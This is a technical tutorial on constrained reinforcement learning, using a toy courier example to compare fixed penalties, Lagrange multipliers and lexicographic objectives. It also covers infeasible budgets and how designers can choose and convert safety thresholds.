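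Training a randomised policy and then always using its most likely action can break the budget. The courier's best policy takes Fast three-quarters of the time, so the courier would then take Fast every time and exceed the budget. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the effect of switching off randomness at deployment, but under assumptions that reward and cost vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, which does not hold for a choice between three routes. It is safer to measure the policy's cost in exactly the form in which it will run.

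### A fixed penalty jumps over the budget

Many designers replace the limit with a penalty and maximise R − λC for some fixed λ. This is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, so any standard algorithm applies. The courier's three routes then score as follows.

| λ | Slow: 2 − λ | Medium: 5 − 4λ | Fast: 10 − 5λ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0.5 | Fast |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | Slow and Fast tie |
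| 2.1 | −0.1 | −3.4 | −0.5 | Slow |

As λ passes 2, the average cost jumps from 5 to 1 without stopping at 4. At exactly λ = 2, every mixture of Slow and Fast scores 0. The policy we want is one of these mixtures, but because they all score the same, a learning algorithm may return a different one.

Medium, the best deterministic policy, is not optimal for any λ, because it matches or beats Slow only when λ ≤ 1 and Fast only when λ ≥ 5. A fixed penalty therefore fails whether or not randomising is allowed. If it is allowed, the right policy ties with wrong ones. If it isn't, the right policy is Medium, which lies below the line between Slow and Fast, so one of them always scores higher.

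Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show the second kind of failure in *Position*, for neural network training, where mixing is not normally an option. Their example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The constrained solution is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty c sin x puts the minimum at π/2 when c is below 1, which violates the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which gives up more performance than the limit requires.

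Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes a lot of computation, because λ sets the exchange rate between reward and cost, not the level of cost. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, the task was to remove at least half of a network's parameters while losing as little performance as possible. A search over penalties needed seven full training runs, while a method that adjusts the penalty during training can solve the problem in one. For the courier, the search would never end, since every run would produce an average cost of 5 or 1.

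Ramirez and colleagues also argue that budgets are better for accountability than penalties. Raising a budget from 4 to 5 openly relaxes a requirement, but lowering λ from 2.1 to 1.9 looks like routine tuning, even though it moves the courier from the safest policy to the most dangerous one. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, and they acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a policy that meets a limit in training may exceed it on new data.

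### Why even the right multiplier is not enough

The courier's optimal multiplier is 2, since each extra unit of budget between 1 and 5 is worth 2 in reward. To see why knowing this number doesn't solve the problem, consider the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The CMDP is equivalent to choosing π to maximise the lowest value of L over all λ ≥ 0. If a policy is over budget, a large enough λ makes L as low as we like. If it is within budget, the lowest value is R(π), at λ = 0.

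An optimal policy and its multiplier form a saddle point, which requires two things at once:

- given λ, no other policy makes L higher;
- given the policy, no other λ ≥ 0 makes L lower.

A fixed penalty uses only the condition on the policy. At λ = 2 and d = 4, every mixture of Slow and Fast has L = 8 and satisfies that condition. The condition on λ rules out all but one of these mixtures. If C is below 4, lowering λ to 0 reduces L, and if C is above 4, raising λ reduces L without limit. Changing λ has no effect only when C = 4, which is the mixture with 3/4 Fast.

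Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected result. But if the player always chooses rock, the opponent can gain by switching to paper. The opponent can exploit any strategy except playing all three moves with equal probability.

Beutler and Ross's proof gives a usable method for this if some policy costs strictly less than the budget d. Increasing λ never raises the cost of the optimal policy, so a search can find the λ at which the cost crosses the budget. The designer then takes one optimal policy from each side of the crossing and mixes them so that the average cost equals d.

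Algorithms that adjust λ during training run into the same tie. They raise λ when cost is over budget and lower it when cost is under, so the courier's policy can keep switching between Fast and Slow. Averaged over training, the behaviour may be right even though no single policy is. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitored sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. If both sites have a lower weight than the base, the agent spends half its time at the base and cannot meet both requirements. If either site has a higher weight than the base, the agent settles at the site with the highest weight. If all three weights are equal, every policy scores the same.

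Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier after training. The agent learns the best policy for each λ, treats λ as part of its state, and updates it from the costs it observes during deployment. Suppose the courier changes λ by η × (expected cost − 4) after each delivery, where η is a small step size. Each Fast delivery then raises λ by η and each Slow one lowers it by 3η, so over time the courier takes Fast three times for every Slow. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such a run meets its long-run average limits with probability 1 and earns close to the optimum when the steps are small. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with some slack. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer freezes λ.

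### When a large penalty reproduces the strict order

A fixed penalty can do better at imitating the strict objective, whose optimum is a corner. For the courier, any λ above 2 selects Slow, which is also the strict choice. In general, let R* be the best reward among policies with the minimum cost m. A penalty selects the strict optimum if λ is larger than

(R(π) − R*) / (C(π) − m)

for every deterministic policy π that costs more than m. A finite MDP has finitely many such policies, so a large enough λ always exists.

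However, this λ depends on the MDP. If the fee for Fast rises from 10 to 100, λ has to exceed 98/4 = 24.5. If a new route costs 1.01 and earns 5, λ has to exceed 3/0.01 = 300. No single λ is large enough for every MDP, so a designer who doesn't know the possible rewards and costs can't tell whether a given λ will work.

Even within one town, no fixed penalty can reproduce the whole strict ranking. The strict order puts Medium, with cost 4 and reward 5, above a Slow-Fast mixture with cost 4.001 and reward 8.002. A penalty gives the same order only if λ is above 3,002, and the required λ grows without limit as the mixture's cost falls towards 4.

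The general reason lies in the axioms of expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a set of preferences over gambles has a single numerical utility exactly when it is complete, is transitive and satisfies two further axioms:

- **Independence:** if gamble A is better than B, then mixing both with a third gamble in the same proportions leaves A's mixture better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

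Shakerinava and colleagues show that their Safety First axiom is incompatible with continuity. Let A and B be safe gambles with A better than B, and let C be the disaster. Any mixture of A and C with a positive chance of disaster is worse than B, but at zero chance the mixture is A, which is better than B. The preference therefore switches without the tie that continuity requires. Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the other axioms lead to utilities that are lists of numbers compared in lexicographic order. For a single kind of disaster, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding it and the ordinary utility of the safe outcomes. They add that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed, which agrees with the calculation above.

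An objective can need randomising only if it violates independence. When independence holds, mixing a policy with a worse one never improves on the better of the two. The thresholded ranking at d = 4 violates independence. It ranks Medium above Fast because Fast is over the threshold. But if we mix each equally with Slow, both mixtures are within the threshold, and the one with Fast ranks higher, at 6 against 3.5.

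| Objective | Independence | Continuity | Some deterministic policy is always optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict lexicographic | yes | no | yes |
| Thresholded, or CMDP | no | no | no |

The table assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1.

### Checking a reward written by hand

Designers sometimes write their own formula to express a priority order as a single number, and such a formula is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes training a language model to write research proposals. Another model judges each proposal on five primary items, such as feasibility and method, and four secondary items, such as writing and length. The paper states that primary items come first. The printed reward is the number of primary passes if at least four primary items pass, and otherwise the number of passes on all nine items.

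| Primary passes | Secondary passes | Printed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

A proposal that passes three primary and all four secondary items scores 7, while a perfect proposal scores 5. A proposal that fails every primary item can tie with one that passes four.

The formula may be misprinted. Swapping its two cases would make the perfect score 9 and always score four primary passes above three. But the explanation beside the formula describes the cases as printed, so a typesetting slip would not account for both, and the code may differ from either. The results don't settle the question. After feedback, the trained model beat the base model on all five primary items, but it passed only about 3.2 of them on average, so many proposals may have stayed below the point where the printed reward drops.

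A designer can catch this kind of error by listing the possible outcomes in the intended order and checking that the reward never falls as the outcome improves. With P primary and S secondary passes, the reward 5P + S would satisfy this check for a strict order, because four secondary passes can never outweigh one primary pass. It still behaves like a fixed penalty when training maximises the average reward. A model that averages 0.1 fewer primary passes and 0.6 more secondary passes per proposal increases its expected reward by 0.1, although comparing average primary passes first would rank it lower.

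## What happens when the threshold cannot be met

Suppose the company lowers the courier's budget to 0.5, which is less than any route costs on average. The CMDP then has no solution, while the thresholded objective falls back to Slow, with a cost of 1 and a reward of 2.

Most work on CMDPs assumes that some policy meets the constraints. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes this assumption, and Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, found few papers that do without it. Designers often can't check in advance whether it holds. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of robots whose safety limits differ between training and the real world, which is hard to model.

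Papers also use "infeasible" for a policy that exceeds a budget other policies could meet. *CSPO* (2026) addresses that problem by scaling each correction according to how steeply the cost changes, so that training returns to the budget without overshooting. No courier policy can meet a budget of 0.5, so these corrections cannot bring the courier within it.

### Testing feasibility first

Whether a limit d on average cost can be met can be tested by minimising cost alone and checking that the minimum, m, is at most d. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same comparison in every state. If the lowest expected future cost from a state is within the budget, some policy can keep the expected cost from that state within the budget.

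When there are several limits, the designer has to test them together. In the earlier example, a budget of 2 can be met for damage or for noise, but not for both at once. The designer can solve one linear program to find the smallest amount t that must be added to every budget so that a single policy can meet them all. If t is zero or negative, the original budgets are compatible. In the example t is 0.5, and the policy chooses Slow or Medium with equal probability, which gives an expected value of 2.5 for both damage and noise.

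A limit on every episode is harder to meet than one on the average. If Fast were the only option open, an average budget of 10 would be feasible, but one delivery in ten would still incur a cost of 50. The guarantees in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* require a policy that meets the limit along every path an adversary could produce, not only in expectation. To test whether the courier can meet a per-episode limit, the designer minimises the expected excess over that limit and checks whether it reaches zero.

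These tests are exact for a small, known model. A learning algorithm gives only the cost of the best policy it has found so far, which may be well above m. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a car must brake before it enters a forbidden region. The task was feasible, but after 50 training steps the policy still failed to stop the car in time. After 10,000 steps, it kept the car out of the region.

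Finding a policy that stays within the budget therefore shows that the budget is feasible, apart from measurement error, but failing to find one in training is only weak evidence that it is infeasible. To show that a budget is infeasible, the designer needs a lower bound on cost, perhaps from a simplified model that makes the task easier. If the minimum cost in that model is more than d, no policy can meet the budget in the real task.

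Measurement error can be large when harm is rare. Ten test deliveries on Fast, the most dangerous route, have a 35% chance of doing no damage, and a budget of 0.5 would then look feasible there. When m is close to d, even small errors matter. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) warns that arbitrarily good approximations of the expected values can still give misleading results.

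### What a Lagrange multiplier does

Training methods that adjust the multiplier λ, such as *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), raise it until the constraint holds. If no policy can meet the constraint, λ keeps rising.

Suppose the courier starts at λ = 0 with d = 0.5, and each update adds 0.1 × (C − 0.5) to λ. The courier begins on Fast, which is 4.5 over budget, so each update adds 0.45. After five updates λ is 2.25, above the switching point of 2, so the courier moves to Slow. Slow is still 0.5 over budget, so each further update adds 0.05. After another 1,000 updates λ is 52.25 and the courier is still on Slow.

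*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that, in theory, an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier. For the courier on Slow, the Lagrangian is 2 − 0.5λ, which has no minimum over λ.

The policy therefore ends up at minimum cost, as it would under the thresholded ranking. With exact optimisation it would also have the highest reward among the policies at that cost, since a large enough penalty reproduces the strict order. But training is not exact, and at λ = 52 an error of 0.1 in the estimated cost counts as much as 5.2 in reward, so the agent may be unable to tell which of two equally safe policies earns more. Capping λ limits this problem, but a cap below 2 would leave the courier on Fast.

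An inflated multiplier also takes time to come down. If the company raises the budget to 4 after those 1,000 updates, Slow is 3 under budget, so each update lowers λ by 0.3. The courier leaves Slow after 168 updates.

The size of the multiplier can serve as a warning that the limit can't be met. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) learns a separate multiplier for each state. It is zero where the limit isn't binding, positive and finite where it is, and grows towards infinity where no policy can meet the limit from that state. No training run reaches infinity, so the designer has to judge from the trend. Once the policy has settled at minimum cost, each update increases λ by the step size times m − d, so dividing the courier's increase of 0.05 by the step size gives the gap of 0.5. But λ also grows while an agent is slow to learn a feasible task, so its growth doesn't prove that the limit is infeasible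 any more than a learned minimum does.

### What a lexicographic method does

At d = 0.5, every policy is below the safety threshold, so under the thresholded ranking reward only breaks ties between equally safe policies. Whether an algorithm ever breaks those ties depends on when it switches from optimizing safety to optimizing reward.

The policy-gradient algorithm by Tercan and Prabhu improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold. If the safety threshold is unreachable, that objective is always safety. Suppose a second slow road also has a cost of 1 but gives a reward of 3 instead of 2. The second road ranks higher, but the algorithm doesn't favor it because it is still improving safety, and the two roads are equally safe.

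The algorithms by Skalse and colleagues move on when the first objective stops improving, so they do break ties, but they may move on too early. In one test, an agent drove a car through a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions as the first objective. Agents trained with every algorithm they tried collided about as often as a random agent, and the lexicographic agents then learned to reach the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. A designer who put avoiding collisions first might prefer training to halt before the second stage, which would be possible if the algorithm compared the first stage's cost with d before continuing.

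### "As safe as possible" has several meanings

If the limit applies to the average, the safest policy is the one with the lowest expected cost. If it applies to each episode, the designer also has to define what counts as a smaller failure. At d = 0.5, the courier's routes compare as follows.

| Route | Deliveries over budget | Expected excess | Worst delivery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
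| Medium | 100% | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fast | 10% | 4.95 | 50 | 10 |

Slow has the smallest expected and worst-case excess, but it exceeds the limit in every episode. Fast exceeds the limit least often, but by much more when it does. A thresholded objective that clips each episode's cost therefore selects Slow, while one based on the probability of staying within the limit selects Fast.

The second result means that tightening a limit can make the agent more dangerous. When the budget is d = 4 and 5% of deliveries may exceed it, the courier takes Fast half the time, and 5% of deliveries end in disaster. If the company lowers d to 0.5 and keeps the 5% allowance, no policy can meet it. Fast comes closest, with 10% of deliveries over budget, so the courier always takes it, and the disaster rate rises from 5% to 10%.

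*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) first identifies the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint at every later step. In all other states, its fallback is to minimise the size of future violations. For damage, size is usually a better measure than frequency. Frequency may be the right measure when every breach is equally bad, for instance when any temperature above the limit ruins a sample.

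### Which limit gives way

When damage and noise both have a budget of 2 and no policy can meet both, a thresholded lexicographic objective keeps the higher-priority cost within its budget and lets the other exceed its own. A CMDP doesn't rank its constraints, so an algorithm that still returns a policy needs a separate rule for choosing one.

Tercan and Prabhu describe one such rule, by Uchibe and Doya, which ignores the most violated constraints until an acceptable update exists. Suppose the courier is partway through training and takes Medium 40% of the time and Slow otherwise. Damage is then 2.2 and noise 2.8, and no change of policy reduces both, so the rule ignores noise. At 60% Medium, damage is 2.8 and noise 2.2, so it ignores damage. Which constraint the rule ignores therefore depends on the current policy in training. Tercan and Prabhu consider this unacceptable when the designer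 has stated an order of priority.

Another rule is to find the nearest problem that has a solution. The algorithm by Grontas and colleagues alternates between two sets of occupancy measures, those that some policy can produce and those that satisfy the limits. If the sets don't overlap, one of the algorithm's internal variables drifts forever, and its change per step converges to the smallest shift that would make the sets meet. The designer can use this shift to choose the direction in which to relax the limits. Because the drift can stall at a misleading value for a while, Grontas and colleagues instead declare the problem infeasible when the policy has stopped changing but still breaks a limit.

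They tried this on a grid of 625 cells with 45 obstacles, where the agent had one limit on collisions and another on path length. With a very strict collision limit and a loose path limit, the agent avoided obstacles and headed for the destination only if it ended up nearby. When they tightened the path limit as well, the policy appeared to choose at random between taking a route to the destination that was not safe enough and wandering around a safe part of the grid without arriving. This may be the closest policy on average, but a designer is unlikely to want it.

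"Nearest" also depends on how the algorithm measures distance. If it minimises the sum of squared violations, the courier with two budgets of 2 chooses Slow and Medium with equal probability and exceeds each budget by 0.5. If the company then records noise in units a tenth the size, the noise figures become ten times larger and the same rule puts almost all of the violation on damage, which rises from 2.5 to 2.99. The method by Grontas and colleagues measures distance between occupancy measures instead, so it would choose Medium 51% of the time in either unit.

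*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) compares equal and ranked limits directly. A simulated car was trained to copy an expert driver, with one limit on total acceleration and another that required enough braking to avoid a pedestrian. These limits can conflict. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 5 metres from a pedestrian, has to brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time, which an acceleration limit of, say, 6 m/s² would forbid.

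Their method penalises violations of both limits, but shrinks the penalty on acceleration relative to the one on braking as training proceeds. For convex problems, they prove that it converges to a lexicographic solution, which satisfies the braking limit first, then minimises the violation of the acceleration limit, then copies the expert as closely as possible. The proof requires that the braking limit can be met by itself. If both limits can be met together, the method solves the original constrained problem.

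| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both limits, equal priority | 14% |
| Both limits, braking first | 0% |

When the two limits had equal priority, the car still broke both, but less than the expert did. The proof doesn't cover this experiment because training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but the results follow the predicted order.

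*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims more broadly that safe reinforcement learning generally optimises over an unordered set of constraints, "which results in infeasibility when constraints are conflicting". Its algorithm ranks the subtasks. At each update, it considers the directions that don't make any higher-priority subtask worse and picks the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority subtask. If there is no such direction, it drops the lowest-priority subtask and tries again. The paper presents this as a way to avoid tuning thresholds with prior knowledge.

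The claim is right that an unordered CMDP can't resolve a conflict, but ranking the constraints only determines which one to sacrifice and doesn't make them compatible. The algorithm also detects conflicts between gradients, which can occur even when the budgets are compatible. For example, the courier can meet both a damage budget of 4 and a noise budget of 3. But without thresholds the ranking is strict, and if damage comes first, a courier who has reached Slow can never take Medium to reduce noise, because that would increase damage.

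Qiu and colleagues compare their algorithm only with other lexicographic ones, in two-dimensional navigation, so their experiments don't test the claim about constrained methods. With one goal, their agent reached it and avoided the obstacle, while the others earned more from the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. The three subtasks were compatible, so this tested whether the algorithms could learn them together, not how they handle conflicts. With two goals, swapping their priorities changed which way the agent tended to go round the obstacle, as it should.

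### Relaxing the limit at a price

Hounie and colleagues propose that the designer set a penalty for relaxing each limit instead of fixing the order in which limits are relaxed. If raising a limit by u incurs a penalty h(u), the algorithm raises it until a further increase would add more to the penalty than to performance. They call this resilient constrained learning and developed it for supervised learning. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro extended it to CMDPs, where the agent chooses the policy and the relaxation together to maximise reward minus h(u).

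If h(u) = u²/2 and the budget is 0.5, the best relaxation is u = 2, because each extra unit of budget between costs of 1 and 5 adds 2 to the courier's reward and the marginal penalty is u. The budget rises to 2.5, and the courier takes Fast three times in eight and earns 5. A relaxation of 0.5 would have been enough to make the problem feasible, but the penalty would have to be at least four times as steep to keep the courier on Slow.

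The same penalty also affects feasible budgets. With d = 4, the best relaxation is 1, so the courier takes Fast every time. The method is designed to relax limits that can be met only by giving up a lot of reward, as well as limits that cannot be met at all. It suits targets the designer considers negotiable. The thresholded objective is the better choice for a designer who wants to relax the safety limit only when it cannot be met.

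### Carry on, or stop and report?

Skalse and colleagues value an objective that makes the agent as safe as possible without requiring prior knowledge of how safe it can be. *Resilient Control* (2020) takes a similar view of machines that suffer a serious shock. In situations that would count as failure under robust control, a resilient controller changes its requirements and violates some of them in a controlled way in an attempt to save part of the mission.

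The opposing argument is that failure is useful information. If no policy meets a damage limit of 0.5, the limit may be wrong, the cost may include unavoidable harm, or the job may be too dangerous to do, and the designer needs to find out which. McMahan's exact algorithm for deterministic policies reports "infeasible" in this situation, so the designer knows there is a problem to investigate. A thresholded objective returns a policy whether or not any policy can meet the limit. On the icy day in the earlier example, that policy keeps the courier delivering at an expected cost of 6 under a nominal limit of 4, and the violation goes unnoticed unless someone compares the two numbers.

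Much of the disagreement depends on whether the agent can stop safely. A courier at the depot can refuse the job, but a car at speed has no safe equivalent, because braking hard and handing control to a surprised driver are both risky. If stopping is possible, it should be included among the actions, with a constraint cost that reflects its risk. If refusing had zero constraint cost, any non-negative budget would be feasible, and the CMDP and the thresholded objective would agree again.

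However, adding the option to refuse can backfire when the limit applies to the average cost. On ice, Fast has a cost of 10 and a reward of 10, which is the best ratio of reward to cost. If refusing has zero cost and zero reward, the best policy under a budget of 4 is to refuse six jobs in ten and take Fast for the rest. The refusals lower the average cost enough to let the courier take the most dangerous route on the other jobs. As with randomised routes, applying the limit once the route is known fixes this.

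Another way to stop is to switch to a fallback policy. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent follows a given policy whenever it cannot find one within the limits by calculation. The given policy is itself within the limits, so the method deals with uncertainty during learning. If no policy available to the agent can meet the limits, the only safe fallback may be a person or another system.

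The case for refusal is strongest before deployment. If the feasibility test gives m > d, the designer has time to revise the budget, add a safer action or cancel the project, and there is little reason to let an algorithm choose the new limit. During an episode, the agent may reach a state from which it can no longer meet the limit, and the designer may be unavailable. The thresholded fallback is more useful then, provided the designer has already chosen which kind of violation to minimise. The agent can still raise an alarm while it limits the damage, and hand over control once that is safer than continuing.

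## How to set the threshold value

A company that sets d = 4 is deciding how much damage it will accept, and someone there should be able to defend the number. The steps below assume that the designer has already decided whether the limit applies to the average or to each episode, and the examples use the average. The steps should be followed in order so that the designer decides how much harm is acceptable before seeing how much reward a looser limit would bring.

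### State the harm in a unit people can judge

An insurer, a regulator or a resident can debate a limit of two collisions per thousand trips, but a budget of 25 "cost units" is hard to defend because nobody outside the project knows what a unit is. The collision limit becomes a budget of 0.002 if each collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, because the expected undiscounted cost of a trip is then the expected number of collisions.

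A cost of this kind is called an indicator cost. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) recommend it for specifying how often an agent may do something. Their agents, meant for video games, had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. These percentages give the thresholds directly. They point out that earlier researchers who used arbitrary cost functions first had to train an unconstrained agent to learn the typical range of costs.

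In the same study, penalties rarely produced that behaviour. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations of penalty weights produced an agent that met both and did the task well. With three requirements, none of 343 combinations did.

The designer also has to choose whether the limit applies per step, per episode or per completed task. If the limit is 1% of time in lava, an agent can meet it by crossing lava for 10 steps and then standing somewhere safe for 990. If the limit is on the total per episode, the agent can lower its total by ending the episode early, and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) warns that this makes measured costs look small. A limit per completed delivery removes both incentives. It still fits into a CMDP, because "at most d per completed delivery" is the same as requiring that expected cost minus d times the expected number of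 completed deliveries be at most 0.

Indicator costs ignore severity, so a scratch counts as much as a broken leg. To account for severity, a designer can give each kind of event its own indicator and limit, or use a graded cost. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) uses both indicator and graded costs. A robot incurs a fixed cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit, but a cost that grows with its height above a threshold. A graded cost also needs a meaningful unit. If one unit of the courier's damage is ten euros of repairs, d = 4 limits the average repair bill to 40 euros per delivery.

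At this point the designer should write down the largest acceptable number and the reason for it.

### Find the range in which the budget matters

A budget affects the trade-off between reward and cost only if it lies between m, the minimum attainable cost, and the cost of the policy that maximises reward with no limit (the lowest-cost such policy, if there are several). For the courier, this range is 1 to 5.

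A budget above the ceiling has no effect on the policy. With a budget of 20, for example, the courier takes Fast every time and the average damage is 5, the same as with no limit. If the budget is below the floor, no policy can meet it.

A training run that minimises cost estimates the lowest useful threshold, and one that ignores cost estimates the highest. If the largest acceptable cost is below this range, the task is too dangerous with the available actions. If it is above the range, the designer doesn't need a constraint yet, although a change in the environment could make one necessary.

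Some designers set the budget as a fraction of the ceiling, like the half-fuel limit in the search-and-rescue problem that Miura and colleagues adapted. This is convenient but ignores the floor. On a usual day, half of the courier's ceiling is 2.5, which is feasible. On ice, the ceiling is 10 and the floor is 6, so no policy could meet the resulting limit of 5.

### Trace the best reward against the budget

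Let V(d) be the highest reward available within budget d. For the courier,

V(d) = 2d for d between 1 and 5, and V(d) = 10 above that.

The slope of this curve is the shadow price, the reward gained by raising the budget by one unit. It equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is 2 for the courier, so a solver that uses multipliers already computes it. A company that keeps the budget at 4 instead of 5 gives up 2 in fees to avoid 1 in damage, and it should be able to justify that choice.

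Because the courier's curve is a straight line, no budget on it stands out. The company should choose a budget of 5 if it values a unit of damage at less than 2, and a budget of 1 if it values it at more than 2. A budget in between needs another justification, such as a contract or a regulation.

A kink in the curve makes the budget easier to choose. Suppose the town opens a bridge, which adds a route with a cost of 2 and a reward of 7. The curve now rises from (1, 2) to (2, 7) with a slope of 5, and then to (5, 10) with a slope of 1. At a budget of 2, raising the budget by one unit adds only 1 to the reward, while lowering it by one unit loses 5. A budget of 2 is therefore best for anyone who values a unit of damage at between 1 and 5 units of reward, so people can agree on the budget even if they disagree about the exact value. The kink doesn't show whether a cost of 2 is acceptable, because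 its position depends only on the available routes.

If the agent may randomise, the curve is concave, since mixing two policies gives every point on the line between them. One solved budget then limits the reward at all the others:

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d)

where λ is the multiplier found at d. For the original courier, solving d = 3 gives a reward of 6 and a multiplier of 2, so the reward at d = 4 can be at most 8. A few solved budgets are often enough to sketch the whole curve. For deterministic policies the curve is a staircase, with steps at 4 and 5 for the courier. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the designer should look for the steps instead.

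*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traced the shadow price for a language model. Two other models score each response, one for helpfulness (the reward) and one for harmfulness (the cost, which can be negative). The paper's method, LARA, samples 20 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost. A binary search finds the λ for a given budget, and trying another budget takes little compute because the language model stays unchanged.

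| Budget | Shadow price λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The ceiling is about −3.5, which the model reaches with no penalty on harm, and the floor lies between −4.52 and −5. A designer who tried only −3 and −5 would find that the first limit has no effect and the second can't be met. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.5 makes the penalty on harm needed to meet it ten times higher, which is a sign that the limit is close to the floor.

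*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2025) presents IPRO, a method that finds the possible trade-offs by solving a series of constrained problems. Suppose the courier must always take the same route. IPRO starts from the two extremes, Slow and Fast, and uses a solver to look for a policy that costs less than 5 and earns more than 2. The solver returns Medium. No policy beats Medium on both counts, so any remaining option must either cost less than 4 and earn between 2 and 5, or cost between 4 and 5 and earn more than 5. Two more searches find no policy in either region, so IPRO stops.

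Röpke and colleagues prove that a CMDP solver can answer these queries. After each query, the unexplored regions give an upper bound on how far any missed policy can be from those already found. The number of queries grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each objective's range is ten times the tolerance, the worst case is 19 queries for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four.

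In a test where a submarine collects treasure while saving fuel, IPRO found every trade-off in every run with two of the three learning algorithms tested. Two methods based on weighted sums missed some trade-offs, just as a fixed penalty misses Medium. IPRO's guarantees assume a reliable solver. A neural network is not reliable in this sense, so IPRO also includes a procedure for correcting earlier answers that turn out to be wrong.

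### Choose an absolute limit or a slack

An external safety standard calls for an absolute threshold, because a slack would loosen when the roads got icy.

Slack suits an unfamiliar environment, where the designer doesn't know m and a guess at an absolute limit could easily fall outside the useful range. A limit of m + δ is always feasible, and it has an effect as long as δ is smaller than the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Once the designer knows the environment better, they can replace the slack with an absolute limit.

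The two can also work together. If D is the largest acceptable cost, the designer can set

d = min(m + δ, D)

and stop to investigate if m is above D. With δ = 1 and D = 4, the courier's budget is 2 on a usual day and 4 during the roadworks. On ice, m is 6, so the company has to decide whether to deliver at all.

Errors in learned values are another reason to consider slack. Li and Czarnecki calculate that when an algorithm clips its values at a fixed threshold τ in every state, the neural network's error can be at most (1 − 1/γ)τ. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of −0.5, underestimating the next state's value by just over 0.005 can make a safe action appear to miss the threshold. With slack, the algorithm compares each action with the best one, so an error that affects all actions equally cancels out.

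### Convert the units

The designer usually thinks in totals per episode, while many algorithms use discounted sums. Suppose the limit is 25 cost units over an episode of 1,000 steps. That is 0.025 per step. If the cost is spread evenly, the discounted budget at γ = 0.99 is

0.025 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5.

A rate of x per step over T steps becomes a discounted total of x(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Roy and colleagues divide by the same factor to convert a discounted budget into a rate.

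The discounted budget can mislead when costs are not spread evenly. Suppose an agent incurs no cost for 367 steps and then a cost of 1 on each of the remaining 633. Its discounted cost would be just under 2.5, which is within the budget, but its actual total would be 633 instead of 25. A single cost of 25 in the first step would meet the original limit but be ten times the discounted budget. Wherever possible, the designer should therefore state and check the limit without discounting. Roy and colleagues weight all steps equally when they compare the cost with its limit, and discount only inside the network that predicts future cost, to keep training stable.

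The conversion to a per-step threshold is easy to get wrong because it depends on whether the limit is a discounted or a plain total. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a benchmark limit of d = 25 into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ), which is correct if 25 is a discounted total. If 25 is a plain total over 1,000 steps, the true rate is 0.025 per step, but the formula gives 0.25 at γ = 0.99 and is correct only at γ = 0.999. The paper also checks its agents against the original limit of 25, which would expose a mismatch.

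### Train below the real limit

A policy trained to have an average cost of exactly 4 will often exceed 4 in a test, and may exceed it by more when conditions change. The training budget should therefore be lower than the real limit.

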